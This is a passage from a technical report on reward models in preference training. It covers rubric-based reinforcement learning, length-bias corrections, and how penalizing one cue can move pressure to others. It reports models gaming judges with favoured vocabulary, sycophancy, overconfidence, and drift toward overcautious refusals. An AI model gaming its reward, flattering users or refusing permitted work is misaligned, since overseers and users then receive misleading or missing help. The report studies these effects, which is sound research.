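A rubric lists criteria for a particular answer and can draw attention to properties a rater would otherwise miss. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric could include "asks whether the user takes a diuretic". Even a grader with no medical training could then check whether the answer does this.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used such criteria in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and attention to risk, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier really exists. A good answer must clearly retract the claim, avoid inventing another source and summarize the evidence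 with appropriate uncertainty. The paper does not name the person or model that applied the criteria during training.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. A baseline model used only the standard mixture and the same amount of computation. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained with the added conversations scored 0.607 on average, and the baseline scored 0.406. For truthfulness alone, the scores were 0.542 and 0.371. The model trained with the added conversations also did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently designed evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

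The most informative comparison kept the conversations the same and changed the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the specific criteria, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When they rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead, it improved significantly on none, so the conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvements.

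Some of the improvements fix the kind of omission that raters overlook. In one test, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, asked only for calming films. The baseline model and the trained model both recommended films, but the trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and suggested talking to a doctor or pharmacist. In another test, a user with itchy eyes every spring demanded a definite diagnosis. The baseline model called it "classic hay fever", while the trained model said that hay fever was most likely but that it couldn't be certain. Specific criteria can therefore make a model's answers less confident as well as more complete.

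The trained model also refused more often than the baseline: 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% on everyday conversations. To see whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

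The gains were much larger on evaluations that resembled the training. Seven of the 20 evaluations used the same kind of conversation and criteria as the training, and the average gain on those was 0.20, compared with 0.06 on the other 13. The gain was 0.002 on a test of scheming and 0.018 on OpenAI's internal version of HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The gains outside the training criteria were still mostly positive, but refusals accounted for more of them than the overall average suggests. On evaluations based on real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points with refusals included.

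Other checkable abilities did not decline. The trained model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the baseline scored 71.5%. On a test of realistic programming tasks, the trained model scored 30.5% and the baseline scored 23.4%. The researchers did not publish a similar comparison of length or tone, so their results don't show what share of the total change was in persuasive cues.

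The experiment also doesn't show whether the criteria helped by making problems easier to notice. A rubric specifies both what to look for and how much it should matter. A grader asked to reward general helpfulness might identify sudden withdrawal as dangerous and still rate the friendly list of films higher, much as GPT-4 identified factual errors in Wu and Aji's experiment and chose the longer answer anyway. The problem would then be the grader's priorities, and the comparison claim would not explain the result.

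Criteria can also lead a judge to reward cues such as favoured vocabulary. Wahi describes a production system in which a model judge checked whether another model's reasoning matched the reasoning it was supposed to give. The share of answers that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the second model's prompt was changed, but the new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The change was to a prompt rather than a model's parameters, but preference training could teach a model the same shortcut if the judge rewarded it. A criterion such as "shows sound reasoning" is much easier to satisfy with the right words than one such as "warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures", which requires the model to give the warning.

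## Does penalizing one bias remove the pressure or move it?

Developers who find that a reward model overrates a cue often correct the model without changing how raters judge answers. They estimate how much of each score comes from the cue, usually length, and subtract that amount. The risk is that training will then favour another cue, such as a confident tone, and that nobody will notice because the answers are shorter.

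### Subtracting a cue from the score

Lamparth and colleagues describe the repair in general terms. A developer picks some features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ and runs a regression that predicts the reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers. The corrected score leaves out the part that the regression attributes to feature $i$:

$$r = \sum_j g_j\,\phi_j + \text{remainder}, \qquad r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

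If the score goes up by 0.4 points per 100 tokens when the other features stay the same, the correction subtracts 1 point from a 250-token answer and 0.6 points from a 150-token answer. It subtracts points for useful detail as well as for padding.

The plain length penalty uses no regression, and the developer chooses how many points to subtract per token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training succeeded on only one of their three datasets.

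A constant penalty per token also assumes that each token adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The fitted curve rose in almost a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. They then trained the reward model further, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

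$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r,\hat r)\big|$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score predicted from length, and $\rho$ is its correlation with the actual score. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 81% to 74% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and raised it from 57% to 66% where they had preferred the shorter one. A language model trained with DPO on the corrected reward model's choices wrote 174 tokens per answer, compared with 254 without the correction. It won 62% of length-controlled comparisons with its starting point, compared with 59% without the correction and 58% with a plain penalty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, in which case the ideal correlation isn't zero.

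Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal requirement, which is that changing an answer's length and nothing else should not change its score. It is very hard to halve an answer's length and change nothing else, so they enforce a consequence of the requirement instead. They sort answers into length bands and add a penalty for differences between the bands' scores:

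$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in band $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. As they note, equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient. A reward model could still favour padding on some questions and penalize it on others, so that the two effects cancel out.

The same penalty works for other cues. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63%, or to 20% when applied to preferred and rejected answers separately. But the separate version cut accuracy at classifying one group of film reviews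 from 76% to 55%, which is close to guessing. The simpler version raised it to 90%.

Fein and colleagues remove the cue from the reward model's internal activity. They average this activity over wordy answers and over concise ones, and scale the difference between the averages to get a direction $p$ of length one. They then delete the part of each activation $h$ that lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

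This reduced the reward models' biases about length, hedging and answer position. Sycophancy and a preference for particular language models' styles were harder to remove, apparently because no single direction captures them.

Corrections can also go too far. The developers of several recent reward models had curated their training data to avoid rewarding wordiness. Fein and colleagues tested these models on mathematics problems with wrong answers averaging 184 words and correct answers averaging either 171 or 477 words. Several of the models chose the correct answer less often when it was the long one, because they had acquired a bias toward short answers strong enough to make them prefer some wrong ones.

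### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each condition four times.

They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions, requesting an answer and the probability that it was right, and another 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The fourth row of the table gives the chance that a right trivia answer received higher stated confidence than a wrong one:

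| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, on ordinary prompts | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Separating right answers from wrong ones | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
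| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Preference training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the harm came from the penalty. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought that the heavier penalty had worked.

However, there was little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training cut them off at 256. The lighter penalty brought the average back to about where it started, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. Only the heavier penalty did clear harm, and it made answers shorter than they had been before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rewarding brevity than about removing a bias.

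A length penalty more than twice as large as the reward model's actual reliance on length would replace the original bias with a stronger one in the opposite direction. Lamparth and colleagues used fixed penalties instead of estimating that reliance, so their heavier penalty may have done this.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29 to 52%. That is wider than sampling error on 1,000 questions would produce, so the four runs probably differed a lot. All the runs used the same language model, reward model and training prompts.

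### Did the pressure move to confidence?

Reward models give higher scores to confident answers, so Lamparth and colleagues argue that once longer answers no longer scored higher, training made answers more confident instead. They call this reward bias substitution.

The numbers only partly fit this account. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the heavier penalty. Confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so about four fifths of the increase in the gap came from the model giving more wrong answers without lowering its confidence to match.

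The covariance result suggests a simpler explanation. Under weak pressure, subtracting $g$ points per unit of length changes the average of any other feature $f$ by about

$$-\beta\,g\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(\text{length}, f)$$

Hedges take up words, so a model's hedged answers are probably longer than its confident ones. That would make the covariance between length and confidence negative, so a length penalty would raise confidence even if the reward model's score did not depend on confidence. Working through a problem also takes words, so the penalty could discourage reasoning that helps the model find the right answer. Multiple-choice accuracy would fall less, because those answers need only one letter.

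This explanation also fits another team's experiment, which Lamparth and colleagues cite in support of their own account. Under a similar length penalty, the language models drifted toward overcautious refusals. Refusals are short, like confident answers, even though the two are opposites.

The simpler explanation doesn't easily account for the trivia test, because the prompt asks only for a guess and a probability, which leaves any version of the model little room to hedge or reason. If the penalized model still did worse, lack of space can't be the only reason, unless the other versions ignored the instruction and reasoned first. The researchers did not report how long the trivia answers were or how often the model declined to answer.

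Training a model on the length penalty alone, without a reward model, would help decide between the two explanations. If confidence still rose and accuracy still fell, brevity would be enough to explain the result. If neither changed, the reward model's preference for confidence would be the more likely cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a complementary test of whether the reward model scores the trained model's more confident answers higher when length is held fixed.

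If developers trained to a fixed KL distance, the scored features would compete for that distance, so penalizing one would more literally move pressure to the others. This experiment instead fixed the number of training steps and the weight of the KL penalty.

### Why scores on fixed answers can't tell the difference

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to check whether it still scores better answers higher and whether its scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether the bias was removed or moved.

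Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its length, confidence and accuracy, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Users care only about accuracy, and the developer subtracts length from the score. In the test answers, the three features are unrelated. The corrected scores no longer depend on length and follow accuracy more closely than before, so the correction looks like a success.

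Training, however, changes the probabilities of the answers that the language model itself writes, and in those answers length may be related to the other features. If the features follow a normal distribution, the formula above is exact. The table shows the effect of the correction at $\beta = 1$ for four language models. The correlations with length are 0.5 in size, or 0.25 where the table says "slightly", and zero for features it doesn't mention:

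| The model's longer answers tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | The bias is gone |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more overconfidence |
| Slightly more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.25 | The bias has moved |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | The correction removed something useful |

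Every row has the same test scores because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same. The scores would still match across rows if the developer added more test answers, measured more features or knew the true quality of each answer. The test doesn't measure how the features go together in the language model's own answers.

The proof uses the same construction, except that longer answers are more confident in two of the four cases, so removing length makes confidence fall. Lamparth and colleagues count either an increase or a decrease in another cue as redirection. Their definition is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, since a length correction that also reduced overconfidence would count as redirecting the pressure.

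The result has an exception when the test answers come from the same base policy that the developer will train. The developer can then estimate what training will do by weighting each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that rarely appear in the sample.

Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving $\beta$. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can strengthen or weaken optimization without affecting ranking accuracy.

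To see what a correction does, a developer has to optimize against both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the resulting answers on true quality and on the other cues. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is sufficient, but this is true almost by definition because they define the outcomes by how quality and those cues change. The practical difficulty is measuring true quality, which is much harder for advice than for trivia with an answer key.

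### Published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections. One is Fein and colleagues' method, and the other fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the corrections.

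As designed, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all the answers to a set of general instructions, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

These results can differ because some questions call for longer answers than others. Suppose recipes average 300 words and score 2, answers about capital cities average 20 words and score 1, and length doesn't affect the score within either group. Across both groups, the score rises by one point per 280 words. Subtracting this trend from the scores removes the overall correlation with length, but it makes a 400-word recipe score 0.7 points lower than an equally good 200-word one. Best-of-N selection and preference training compare only answers to the same question, so the correction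 gives them a bias against longer answers.

The effect on quality was mostly small. In length-controlled comparisons, answers chosen with the fitted curve did slightly better than the uncorrected selections for two reward models, slightly worse for two and about the same for the fifth, with all five win rates within two points of 50%. On the mathematics problems, though, one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

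Fein and colleagues' method improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, but the fifth model's win rate fell to 46%. Three of the five researchers who ran the retest had helped develop this method, and they used the curve at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. The retest shows that a correction can pass its own check and still fail during selection. Length was the only cue they measured, so the retest doesn't show whether any bias moved elsewhere.

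### What the published evidence leaves out

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found none that reported enough to show that a bias was gone and had not moved:

| Works | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | Quality fell in at least one setting (for two of these, in the retest above) |
| 12 | Quality improved, but the researchers did not track enough other cues |
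| 13 | No separate measurement of how the correction affected the quality of a trained model's answers |

This finding is mainly about what researchers report, and many of the corrections may have worked. One of the five failures is Park and colleagues' length-penalized DPO. The penalty improved results on dialogue, but at one setting it lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

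A length correction can increase sycophancy only if length and sycophancy are related in the model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link in 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had blamed the poster. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. The one-word verdicts that the models gave in a separate query had no reliable link with the length of the longer answers.

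A length penalty might therefore favour answers that side with the user, perhaps because disagreeing politely takes more explanation. But the dataset has only one such answer per model for each post, while training acts on differences among one model's answers to the same prompt. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a right answer when the user objected. That is a different kind of sycophancy, so the result doesn't rule out that the penalty made the model side with users more often.

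### What a developer should measure

A developer who corrects for length should train with and without the correction, or at least run best-of-N selection with the corrected and uncorrected rewards. The comparison should cover length, sycophancy, accuracy on open-ended questions, and how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Whoever judges accuracy should not use the same criteria as the reward model, or the two may share a bias. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with a base model from a different family, because the same correction can help one model and harm another. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction.

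If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting a quarter, half or three quarters of the estimated effect. If one of these levels improves the answers, the full correction was too large. If every level makes the answers worse, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias.

As with GRPO, the extra length can come from the training formula instead of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which answers kept growing after accuracy had levelled off. It recommends changing how the training formula averages over tokens and adding a hard length limit as a backstop. It also tracks the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises if accuracy falls by a larger proportion than length. If the trivia answers in the penalty experiment had been as long as the answers to ordinary prompts, this number would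 have risen from about 364 to 415 under the heavier penalty, even though the answers got shorter.

None of these measurements would detect a missing warning, such as the one about the kidneys in the ibuprofen example. To catch one, a developer would have to list the facts that matter for each test question and count how many remain in the answers after the correction.
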